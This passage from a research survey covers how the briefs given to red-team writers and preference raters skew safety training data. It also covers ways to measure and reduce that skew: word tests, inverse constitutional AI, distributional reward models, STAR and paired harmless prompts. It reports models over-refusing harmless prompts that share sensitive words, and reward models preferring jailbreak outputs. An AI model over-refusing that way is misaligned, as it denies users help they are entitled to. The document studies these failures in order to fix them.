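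A more direct way to find out whether a model relies on certain words is to change a prompt's purpose but keep its vocabulary. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes such a test on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after ordinary safety training. For each of 150 harmful prompts, the researchers generated a harmless one with the same sensitive words but a legitimate purpose, such as education or checking a system's security. The model refused 98.67 per cent of the harmful prompts and 94.67 per cent of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. A version trained to rely less on such words refused 98 per cent of the harmful prompts and 32.67 per cent of the harmless ones.

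This shows what the model learned but not where it learned it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* looks for the source by comparing refused prompts with the training data. The researchers started with harmless requests derived from harmful training prompts. One was about legally retrieving documents from an office filing cabinet. They rephrased these requests to be less and less like the originals, and the models refused them less often as the resemblance faded. Someone who has the brief could then check whether the training prompts behind a refusal also resemble the brief's sample items.

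### Comparing the data with the brief

Parmar and colleagues counted how often patterns from the sample items recurred in question-answering data, and theirs is the only one of these tests that uses the brief itself. For safety data, a researcher could list the phrases, topics and sentence forms in the brief and search the prompts for each. The researcher could also use numerical representations of meaning, like those Movva and colleagues used, to find prompts that are close to a sample item in subject but share none of its words.

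A count of the prompts that match a brief's examples is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a brief suggests asking how to rob a bank and 2 per cent of the prompts are about bank robbery, the brief may be the cause, or workers may have chosen the topic because it is one of the first crimes people think of. The people who wrote the brief may have chosen it for the same reason. Prompts from a similar project with different sample items would give a rough baseline, though the workers and the model under attack would probably differ too.

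A change to the brief during data collection allows a better comparison, because many of the same people work before and after it. If a new topic appears only after a message suggesting it, and only from workers who received the message, the message almost certainly caused it. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's data this way, because the data doesn't record who received the company's later suggestions. Timing alone is weaker evidence, since the model and the workers' experience may have changed in the same weeks.

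### Describing what raters rewarded

Word tests and pattern counts require a researcher to know roughly what to look for. Other methods use the raters' choices to describe what the raters favoured. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) searches for a short list of written principles from which a language model can reconstruct as many of the original choices as possible.

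They first show a language model individual pairs with the raters' choices and ask for principles that might explain them, such as "select the more polite output". They then group similar principles and keep one from each group. Next, the model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records which response the principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant. The final list contains the principles that most improve the reconstruction of the raters' choices.

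The language model has preferences of its own, which could be mistaken for the raters'. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices in a small set of human judgments. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices. With principles extracted from 65 other reversed pairs, it agreed with 66 per cent. So the method can find preferences that the language model doesn't share, although the principles didn't account for a third of the choices.

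To search for biases, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked the ones that looked undesirable and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows some results for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' responses, and for PRISM.

| Principle: select the response that... | Arena: pairs where it applies (%) | Arena: choices it matches (%) | PRISM: pairs where it applies (%) | PRISM: choices it matches (%) |
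|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 97.1 | 57.1 | 96.9 | 57.7 |
| has a numbered list | 45.5 | 62.3 | 17.7 | 71.6 |
| puts neutrality before information | 10.2 | 40.8 | 46.2 | 58.0 |
| is too general and vague | 9.6 | 26.8 | 23.1 | 26.1 |

Raters in the two datasets had opposite views on neutrality. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious topics, where a neutral answer is often more welcome. But the two datasets also involved different people and chatbots, so the table can't show how much of the disagreement about neutrality came from that encouragement.

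Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can match people's choices even if nobody followed it, and that different lists of principles may fit the same data equally well. Few raters would deliberately choose the "overly lengthy" response, but they may have wanted thorough answers, which tend to be longer. Their reason matters less to someone training a reward model, because the model can learn to reward length either way.

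Researchers can check such descriptions by asking people about them. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) did this for preferences that language models had inferred from choices in Chatbot Arena. Raters saw a question, two responses and the earlier choice, and judged why someone had made that choice. They picked the inferred preference over an unrelated one more than 70 per cent of the time. The explanations were therefore plausible to other people, but those people may have been wrong about the original raters' reasons.

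Movva and colleagues start instead with the differences between the two responses in a pair. They convert both responses into numerical representations and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks such data down into a few recognisable parts, then describes each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model writes a description of each feature after seeing five pairs in which that feature is strong, and the researchers keep only descriptions that also fit other pairs. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

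They applied this to seven datasets. On average, the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a full reward model did. In one dataset, 60 per cent of raters' written explanations for their choices matched at least one of the features present in the pair, compared with 33 per cent for features chosen at random. This is only modest support, because people in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made.

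In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. The researchers read the examples and found that the losing refusals were mostly correct and that the winning responses often contained unsafe material. Anthropic's red-team workers had to identify the more harmful response, while Arena's visitors voted for the one they liked better. This probably explains some of the contrast, though the two groups also differed in many other ways.

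Comparisons between datasets can mislead because datasets can differ for reasons other than their instructions. PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, both used an instruction asking people to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style and in whether the chatbot engaged with the topic, while Community Alignment's differed mainly in content, such as whether an answer mentioned the environment. This is probably because PRISM's responses came independently from 21 chatbots, while Community Alignment had one model write four responses with deliberately different values. Raters can only express a preference about something that differs between the responses, so a preference may be missing from a dataset because raters had no chance to show it.

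The features also need to be interpreted carefully. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as left-leaning or in the political centre. After looking at the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of it, even in an answer to a question about recycling.

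### Detecting a mixture of instructions

Developers often pool preference pairs that raters judged under different briefs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affected the raters' choices but wasn't given to the reward model. This could be the rater's identity or mood, or the question in the brief.

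An ordinary reward model gives no warning when this happens. The researchers prove that, if raters compare random pairs and the reward model is flexible enough, it ranks responses by their average probability of beating another response, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. Each brief then influences the ranking in proportion to the number of labels collected under it. A brief about trivial differences in style counts as much as one about serious harm if raters produced as many labels under it.

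Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability of a choice is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A's mean is one point higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins about 92 per cent of the time. If both are 2, it wins only about 64 per cent of the time. Training therefore raises the standard deviation for responses that win under one brief and lose under another.

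To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on the two parts of Anthropic's data separately and together. The first version of their method predicts a mean and standard deviation, and the second predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores. If their measure of explained variation equaled 1, the responses themselves would explain all the variation in scores.

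| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², fixed set of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful part | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless part | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both parts | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a much lower r² for the pooled data, as expected from a mixture of two instructions, although neither had information about which part a pair came from. But a low r² alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because careless raters or strong disagreements between them would also lower it. For example, the harmless part scored lower than the helpful part, which could be because the instructions didn't define harm or because harm is harder to judge. The two versions also gave such different values for the same data that r² is only useful for comparisons within one version.

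A developer who suspects that two different briefs caused a low r² can split the data by brief. If r² rises in both parts, as it did in Anthropic's data, that supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the two parts of Anthropic's data also had partly different workers and different kinds of prompt. Many datasets can't be split this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data often includes timestamps and sometimes rater numbers, but that detailed records of who received which task are often missing.

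Mixing the data can affect safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25.1 per cent of the jailbreaks, while one trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 3.7 per cent. However, the harmlessness-only model was useless for judging helpfulness, with about 50 per cent accuracy.

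In one example, a jailbreak prompt asked for a Wikipedia-style article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The distributional model gave the article a higher mean score than the refusal, but also a higher standard deviation. A cautious developer can rank responses by a low percentile, such as the score each response would exceed 99 per cent of the time. If the article has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, that score is about −3.7. A refusal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets about −1.2, so it ranks higher.

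Ranking responses this way reduced the failure rate on jailbreaks to 20.3 per cent with the first version of the method and 13.4 per cent with the second, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points compared with the ordinary model. Without the cautious ranking, using mean scores alone, both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary reward model.

### Randomly assigning the brief

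All these tests can detect skew that the instructions did not cause and miss skew that the instructions did cause. Only randomly assigning the briefs can isolate their effect, as Kern and colleagues did with five screen layouts.

The briefs should differ only in the part under test. If one version has both a definition of harm and sample items, and the other has neither, researchers can't tell which of them mattered. Across all groups, raters should judge the same items, and writers should attack the same model under the same time limit. Researchers can also test a pay rule, as long as the advertisement promises everyone the same minimum and workers learn the details only after being assigned to a group.

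The researchers also need enough people. Suppose they expect raters to label 30 per cent of responses harmful under one brief and 35 per cent under the other. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If all labels were independent, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.30)²

labels, or about 1,372. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success.

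Labels by the same person aren't independent, because some people are stricter than others. If each rater gives m labels, and any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, researchers must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 3.45. Each group then needs about 4,730 labels, or 95 raters. The table shows the same calculation for other workloads.

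| Labels per rater | Labels needed per group | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,372 | 1,372 |
| 10 | 1,990 | 199 |
| 50 | 4,730 | 95 |
| 200 | 15,020 | 76 |

Asking each rater for more labels soon stops helping. Even with unlimited labels per person, each group would need at least 69 raters. Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer raters. With 50 labels each, 25 raters per group would be enough to distinguish 30 per cent from 40 per cent.

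Experiments with writers probably need more people, because a writer with a favourite template may keep reusing it. If the correlation between prompts by the same writer were 0.3, detecting a rise in a pattern's frequency from 30 to 35 per cent would take about 431 writers per group, with 50 prompts each. Asking more people for fewer prompts each would reduce the total number of prompts needed.

Researchers can test two parts of a brief at once with no more people than they would need to test one. They could form four groups of about 48 raters each that receive a definition, sample items, both or neither. They could then compare everyone who had the definition with everyone who didn't, and do the same for the sample items. But finding out whether sample items matter more when there is no definition requires about four times as many people, for an effect of the same size.

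The unit of analysis should be the rater, not the label. The simplest way to do this is to calculate the share of items each rater labelled harmful and compare the group averages. Researchers should also check whether more raters quit under one brief than under another. If a long brief drives away impatient raters, those who remain are no longer comparable with the raters who had a short one.

To see whether the difference reaches a model, the researchers can train separate copies of the same model on equal amounts of data from each group, repeat the training several times, and run the same tests on every version. For a safety model, the tests should include harmless prompts that contain sensitive words. If raters also label the tests, their labels should cover all the briefs being compared, because otherwise one brief becomes the standard for judging the others.

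The result applies only to the people, items and briefs in the experiment, and it doesn't show which brief produced better labels. If one group labels 5 per cent more responses harmful, those raters may have noticed real dangers or been too strict. Finding out which requires a separate standard, such as a written policy or expert judgment.

Someone who has only a finished dataset and its brief can still run part of this experiment by giving a sample of the items to new raters, half with the original brief and half with a revised one. This would show how much the labels depend on the brief. It couldn't show what the original writers would have written under different instructions, because testing that requires commissioning new prompts.

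## How to change instructions and collection so that less skew arises

Developers who suspect that part of a brief causes skew can change that part before they collect more data. Researchers have tested few such changes in controlled trials with people writing safety data. Most of the evidence comes from other writing tasks, or from safety prompts that language models wrote.

### Assigning what to attack

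Writers who choose their own targets often go for familiar or easy ones. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy that Google DeepMind researchers tried on a proprietary chatbot. A program generated a separate brief for each conversation from up to five parameters:

- the rule in the safety policy that the writer should get the chatbot to break
- how hard the writer should push (low, medium or high)
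- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the writer chose before starting
- for rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target

The program picked the group at random from four labels for race and three for gender, alone or in combination. The researchers collected 8,360 conversations this way in January 2024 and paid people for their time.

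The STAR paper compared its data with Anthropic's red-team data, data from a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. It sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into the same twenty clusters by meaning. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how concentrated each source was.

| Source | Three largest clusters | Share of conversations in them (%) |
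|---|---|---|
| STAR | Bias about women; racism; medical topics | 55.9 |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts; creative writing and sexual content; crime | 52.4 |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords and account security | 42.5 |
| Flagged by users | Advice; software and image analysis; refusals and AI training | 54.6 |

By this measure, STAR's conversations were no more evenly spread than the others. But they clustered in the areas the researchers had targeted, while conversations from the open-ended projects clustered in areas their organisers had not singled out. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones, and that structured ones give more control. The comparison is rough, because the projects also used different people and chatbots, and the chatbots' style may have affected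 the clusters.

Assigned topics cover only what developers think of. About 30 per cent of the conversations that users flagged were in the advice cluster, which contained 1.3 per cent of STAR's conversations and an even smaller share of those in the other two projects. Feffer and colleagues warn that a red-teaming exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions omit. A developer could assign topics for most sessions and leave the rest open to catch harms that the assigned topics miss.

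Even coverage also makes it easier to find narrow weaknesses. STAR's attacks covered the groups fairly evenly, except for a few, such as Asian men and non-binary people, for which the researchers could not recruit enough participants. Neither race nor gender alone significantly affected how often the chatbot failed, but the combination did. The chatbot seemed more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women.

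Weidinger and colleagues say the extra detail cost nothing, though recruiting a diverse group takes effort and people can keep only a limited number of parameters in mind. They don't report training a model on the data, so STAR is evidence about coverage but not about whether better coverage makes a model safer.

### Matching raters and settling disagreements

If most raters are outside the group a conversation concerns, their view will usually decide the label. STAR therefore sent most attacks on a demographic group to raters from that group. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged conversations about matters of public interest.

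Raters from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 per cent of conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. For other raters, the paper's text gives 30 per cent but its tables give 38 or 39, so the gap may be as small as six points. The difference was clear for hate speech (50 per cent against about 40) but could be due to chance for stereotypes (44 against 41). Raters from the group objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Matching the attackers to the group made no clear difference. Attackers got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of conversations about their own group, compared with 29 per cent for outsiders.

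Weidinger and colleagues had two raters judge each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their reasons. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. This arbitration requires a third rater only for disputed items, but every rater must take the time to write an explanation. The researchers did not compare arbitration with a simple majority vote, so we don't know whether it produced better labels.

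The explanations did show where the instructions were unclear. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story "promotes" the stereotypes in it and whether the chatbot is at fault if a user tricked it. A developer can settle such questions by adding a sentence to the rule.

Other disagreements need other solutions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which draws on 132 publications and ten interviews, distinguishes five sources of poor labels:

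| Source of the problem | Possible solution |
|---|---|
| The rater did not follow the instructions | Training, feedback or removing the rater |
| The instructions are ambiguous | Better instructions or categories |
| The item contains too little information | Adding context or removing the item |
| The answer depends on personal values | Clearer instructions about whose values to apply |
| The wrong kind of person, or an AI, did the rating | Different raters |

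Confusing these sources of disagreement can be unfair as well as ineffective. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated widespread disagreement as worker error and refused to pay, although the likelier cause was the instructions or the data. Asking the same people again later can help tell random mistakes from stable differences of opinion, but only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported such a check.

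### Protocols that remove artifacts

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about short passages. One group just wrote questions, and another also had to justify each one. The other two groups completed a tutorial and three practice rounds, with feedback from either experts or other crowdworkers. After each practice round, only the best 80 per cent could continue.

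Each method produced about 1,500 questions. The table shows how often a model chose the right answer without seeing the question, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It also shows how far people outscored a RoBERTa model on questions that all the human checkers had agreed on.

| Method | Cost per question | Model's score without the question (%) | Human lead over the model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
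| Ordinary writing | $1.75 | 69.9 | 7.0 |
| Written justifications | $2.00 | 57.9 | 5.5 |
| Training with crowdworkers' feedback | $5.00 | 57.7 | 9.7 |
| Training with expert feedback | $3.76 | 52.0 | 13.9 |

Expert feedback produced the hardest questions with the fewest clues to the answer. Including the experts' time raises the cost from $3.76 to about $4.23. Written justifications did not make the questions harder, and about 48 per cent of those sampled were copies or near-copies, most of them trivial. A developer who asks red-teamers to explain each attack may get the same result unless someone reads the explanations.

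Only about a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, so the improvement may come from selecting good writers as much as from training them. Expert feedback also had the side effect of producing more generic questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", which made up 15 per cent of that dataset, compared with 3 per cent for ordinary writing. When Nangia and colleagues trained models on the four datasets, no dataset was clearly better than the others, though they may have been too small to show a difference.

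Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, tested four changes to the usual way of collecting NLI data. They collected 8,500 examples with each method and trained models on each dataset. They then trained and tested those models on eight other language tasks.

| Method | Score from the hypothesis alone (%) | Average on other tasks, RoBERTa | Average on other tasks, XLNet |
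|---|---|---|---|
| No NLI training | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Ordinary writing | 57.9 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Writing about a whole paragraph | 48.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Editing a copy of the premise | 40.4 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Editing a similar sentence | 45.1 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Writing a sentence that fits one premise but not another | 56.9 (two labels only) | 69.2 | 66.3 |

Having writers edit a copy of the premise almost removed the link between negative words and contradictions, and it took about as long as ordinary writing. But ordinary writing, despite its artifacts, gave the best training data for both models. About ten professional annotators worked on each method, and many worked on several in turn, so the differences may partly reflect their growing experience. However, that experience would have favoured the later methods over ordinary writing.

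Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, went further and no longer asked workers to write examples. Software paired similar sentences from news or Wikipedia, or paired a sentence with a translation of its foreign-language counterpart, and workers only labelled the pairs. Labelling cost less than writing, so the same budget bought about twice as many examples.

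The negative words disappeared from the contradictions, but word overlap with the premise became a new clue to the label. In the automatically paired news sentences, entailments shared about 47 per cent of their words with the premise, and the other labels about 22 per cent. With ordinary writing, the figures were about 24 and 18 per cent. Training on the automatic pairs lowered RoBERTa's average on five other tasks by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while training on the ordinary data changed it by half a point or less. With BERT, all the datasets helped about equally.

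These results mean that a low score on an artifact test doesn't make a dataset good for training. Bowman and colleagues suggest that giving writers freedom lets them fall into habits but also makes their work varied enough to learn from. Safety developers may still accept slightly weaker data if it stops a model from refusing harmless questions about a minority. The argument for removing artifacts is stronger for test sets, because shortcuts can make a model look better than it is. None of the three experiments used safety data, so a developer who borrows one of these methods should check how the trained model behaves.

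### Changing the sample items

Leaving sample items out of the instructions keeps writers from copying them. This made stock questions much rarer in the small test by Parmar and colleagues, but some writers may need an example to understand the task.

Another option is to give different writers different examples from a large pool. Writers may copy their examples just as often, but the copying is spread over many themes. Suppose writers copy the theme of their example in 30 per cent of their prompts. If they all see the same example, its theme will take up at least 30 per cent of the dataset. If twenty examples with different themes are shared out equally, copying will add only 1.5 per cent of the dataset to each theme.

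The pool of examples has to vary in everything that writers might copy, including theme and sentence form. STAR came close to rotating examples by offering writers random topics from a public list of content categories, but it did not test what difference this made.

### Writing requests in pairs

In paired writing, a writer follows a harmful request with a harmless one that shares as much of its wording as possible. For example, "Write a message that frightens my ex" could be paired with "Write a message that wishes my ex well." A model trained on such pairs can't use the shared words to tell the harmful request from the harmless one.

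Suppose a word appears in 400 prompts, of which 300 are harmful. If writers add a harmless partner with the same word for each harmful prompt, the harmful share falls from 75 per cent to 43 per cent (300 of 700). If they also add a harmful partner for each of the 100 original harmless prompts, the share is exactly half (400 of 800), and the word alone doesn't indicate whether a prompt is harmful.

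Researchers have tested this idea on safety data, but with pairs written by language models. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3-8B, an open model, refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. Training on refusals of harmful political prompts made the model refuse such requests, but the strictest version also raised its refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 2 to 74 per cent.

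The researchers then added harmful prompts and matching harmless ones to the training data, and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. The model became much better at telling the two apart. It refused 4.2 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 32.9, and still refused 87.7 per cent of the harmful ones, down from 91.9. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that the training sets they compared also differed in other ways.

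*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports that adding a few harmless requests closely matched to harmful training prompts can reduce refusals of harmless requests more than adding many general instructions. The researchers supplemented safety training with either 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful prompts or about 22,000 ordinary instructions. A Llama 3 model refused 96 per cent of a set of school maths problems when trained with the ordinary instructions, but only 1 per cent when trained with the matched requests. On a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, refusals fell from nearly 100 to 59 per cent. However, harmful requests also succeeded more often on all three tests, with the rate rising from 1.4 to 8 per cent on one of them.

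Human writers would need extra time to write the second request, and they might develop new habits of wording. If many harmless requests contain "legally", as one model-written request did, a model could learn that the word makes a request acceptable. Reviewers should therefore run the word tests on the finished pairs too.

Developers also need to keep training pairs out of their tests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, then uses the same prompts in one of its tests for over-refusal. The model could do well on that test partly because it remembers the prompts from training.

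### Rewarding good answers and varied attacks

Anthropic regretted asking workers to choose the worse response, but asking for the better one doesn't help if both are bad, so raters also need to be able to reject both and write a better response. If the conversation then continues from a randomly chosen response, the dataset will include what happens after good answers as well as bad ones. This method costs more per conversation and probably uncovers fewer failures per hour. No published comparison shows how much it would improve a model.

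In STAR, one person attacked the chatbot and others judged the conversation, so nobody had to provoke harmful replies while choosing harmless ones.

Paying for variety should make templates less attractive to writers. In the earlier hypothetical comparison of pay rules, cutting the bonus for repeats from $5 to $1 would lower what a writer earns by using a template from $20 an hour to about $4, below the $12 from new ideas. Deciding what counts as a repeat is difficult, since a writer can swap a few words without having a new idea.

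Weidinger and colleagues say nobody had applied schemes that reward important discoveries to human red-teaming of generative AI. Adversarial Nibbler used a similar scheme, a creativity multiplier, but had no comparison group. A simpler option is to pay by the hour and assign topics, as STAR did.

### Testing a brief before using it

Survey researchers often test their questions in advance. In a cognitive interview, a participant works through the questions while thinking aloud, and the researcher notes where the participant hesitates or misunderstands. *Exploring Smart Commercial Building Occupants' Perceptions and Notification Preferences* (2023) describes four such interviews, along with pilot studies that the researchers repeated until no new problems arose.

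The same method works for labelling tasks. For *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018), seven people recorded their thoughts while doing the task, and the researchers rewrote the instructions that had confused them.

A few interviews are enough to find common problems. If a share p of people would misread an instruction, the chance that at least one of n interviews reveals it is

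1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With seven interviews, the chance that at least one reveals a misreading is 92 per cent if 30 per cent of people misread the instruction, but only 30 per cent if 5 per cent do. This assumes that everyone who misreads it shows it in the interview.

Interviews are less useful for finding habits that writers don't notice, such as copying an example. To find these, a developer needs a pilot that produces enough text to count patterns. Bowman and colleagues first collected 100 items with each method, used them to improve the instructions, and left them out of the final dataset. They kept giving feedback during collection to discourage patterns such as shorter sentences for one label. Nangia and colleagues note that papers rarely discuss their pilots, most of which are too small to be conclusive.

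Developers can also look for problems before anyone starts work. In the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues present a checklist of twelve questions about biases a task might encourage. The first is whether workers have a financial, social or other personal reason to judge some items differently. A bonus for every prompt labelled harmful would be such a reason. Designers can use the checklist to look for possible biases, but not to measure their effect.

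*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) recommends repeating a collection, under the same or different conditions, to see whether the labels are stable. Doing this on a small scale would cost less than discovering that the labels are unstable once the dataset is finished.

### Publishing the brief

Publishing a brief helps other people find skew in the data, though it doesn't remove it. Inel and colleagues describe several formats for this kind of documentation, including datasheets for datasets, which record the data's characteristics and recommended uses, and CrowdWorkSheets, which guide developers in documenting their decisions about annotation. They also cite a review of 150 papers that classified Twitter posts. Many of the papers gave little or no information about the instructions, the labellers or their pay.

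Feffer and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret the success rate of red-teaming attacks without the instructions. If publishing the exact text would help attackers, they suggest describing it along their thirteen dimensions. A useful record would also include every version of the instructions and show which one each worker received.

### A rewritten brief

Consider this invented brief:

> Try to make the assistant say something harmful. For example, ask it how to steal a car. After each message, choose the more harmful of its two replies. You earn $1 for every conversation in which the assistant fails.

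It has no definition of harm, only one example, and no reward for anything except failure. A revised version for writers might read:

> In this session, test the rule on dangerous health advice. Read the rule and its borderline cases first. Choose a topic, or press the button for a random suggestion. Phrase your request as a command. Then write a harmless request that shares as many of its words as possible. We also need attempts that the assistant handles well. You earn $20 an hour, plus $1 for each pair that clearly differs from your earlier ones.

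Other writers would receive different rules and sentence forms. A separate brief would go to the raters:

> Which reply is better under the attached rule? If neither is acceptable, say so and write one that is.

| Change | How it should reduce skew | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rule | Writers can't all choose the easiest harms | STAR, on safety data but without a control group |
| Borderline cases | Raters apply the same standard | Randomised test of detailed rules for hate speech |
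| Random topics instead of car theft | Writers don't all copy one example | Small test with question writers |
| Assigned sentence form | Refusals depend less on grammar | Safety training with model-written prompts |
| Harmless partner | Sensitive words also appear in requests the model should answer | Safety training with model-written pairs |
| Keeping failed attacks | The data still covers what the model already refuses | Randomised experiment in question answering |
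| Hourly pay and a variety bonus | Templates no longer pay best | No controlled trial |
| Choosing or writing a better reply | The data contains more good answers | Anthropic's diagnosis, with no comparison |

The new brief is longer and asks for more work, so some writers may skip parts of it. Interviews and a pilot would show which parts. A randomised comparison with the old brief would measure the combined effect of the changes, but not the effect of each one. If the budget allows for testing only one change, the harmless partner is a good choice. It has already reduced over-refusal in models, but it is not yet clear whether people write such pairs as well as language models do.

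## Repairing collected data and using models in place of human writers

Many developers train on data that other people collected years ago, so they can't change the instructions the writers received. They can still remove items, give some items more influence than others, or train the model in a way that makes shortcuts less useful. Developers who need new data can have a language model write or label it, in which case the prompt serves as the instructions.

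### Removing items that are too easy

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes items whose labels a simple classifier can predict too reliably. Researchers first used it to build *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of common sense. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the steps and test them on other datasets:

1. Train a language model on a small random part of the data, such as 10 per cent, and set that part aside.
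2. Use this model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers.
3. Split the items at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on one part, and record which items in the other part it labels correctly.
4. Repeat step 3 with many random splits. An item's predictability score is the share of these predictions that are correct. If the classifiers label an item correctly in 19 of 20 attempts, its score is 0.95.
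5. Remove a batch of the items with the highest scores, provided they are above a threshold, and return to step 3. Stop when too few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Researchers don't have to know in advance what the artifacts are. If contradiction examples containing the word "nobody" are easy to predict, many of them will be removed from the dataset even if no researcher has noticed the pattern.

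Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 items to 182,000. They trained RoBERTa models on the filtered data and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. In the pairs they used, the second sentence contains only words from the first but does not follow from it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three kinds of overlap.

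| Training data | Same words in any order | Unbroken sequence from the first sentence | Complete phrase from the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 items | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| 182,000 items left by AFLite | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The filtered data, with a third as many items, beat the full dataset, although the last score varied widely between training runs. The differences were small on seven other kinds of test item, and the filtered data did slightly worse on three of them.

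With a lower threshold, AFLite left only 92,000 training items. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent on the original data to 62.6 per cent on the filtered data. Part of this drop is expected, because the method removes items that a similar model predicts easily. But people's accuracy also fell, from 88.1 to 77.8 per cent. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy items along with those that are easy only because of an artifact.

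This would be a serious drawback for safety data. A blunt request for a bomb recipe is obviously harmful and so easy to classify, which means AFLite would probably remove many such requests. A model trained on the remaining data would have few examples of refusing them, much like a model trained only on successful attacks. The researchers did not test AFLite on safety data, so the size of this effect is unknown.

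### Training alongside a biased model

Another method keeps all the data but makes a known shortcut less rewarding to learn. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately biased model that sees only the shortcut, such as how many words two sentences share. They then train the main model together with it. For each label, they multiply the two models' probabilities and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

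combined probability of a label ∝ p × b

Here p is the main model's probability for the label and b is the biased model's. Training adjusts only the main model, to make the combined answer correct. Developers then discard the biased model and use the main one.

Suppose the biased model responds to the word "nobody" by giving contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. If the correct label is contradiction, the combined probability of that label is already 0.8 when the main model gives all three labels equal probability, so training does little to teach the main model to rely on the word. If the correct label is entailment, the main model has to give it a probability of about 0.82 to raise its combined probability to one half, so it has to use other evidence in the sentences.

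This product can fail when the shortcut is more reliable for some items than for others, because the main model may learn to cancel out the biased one. Clark and colleagues therefore raised b to the power of g, a number that the main model calculates for each item. When g is zero, the biased model has no influence. The main model sometimes set g close to zero for every item and learned the shortcut itself, so a further version penalises this.

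The researchers compared these methods with reweighting, which weights each training item by one minus the probability the biased model gives to the correct label. Relying on the shortcut lowers a model's score on every test set in the table. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Simple product | Product with g and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI with an added clue that usually gives the label | 69.4 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
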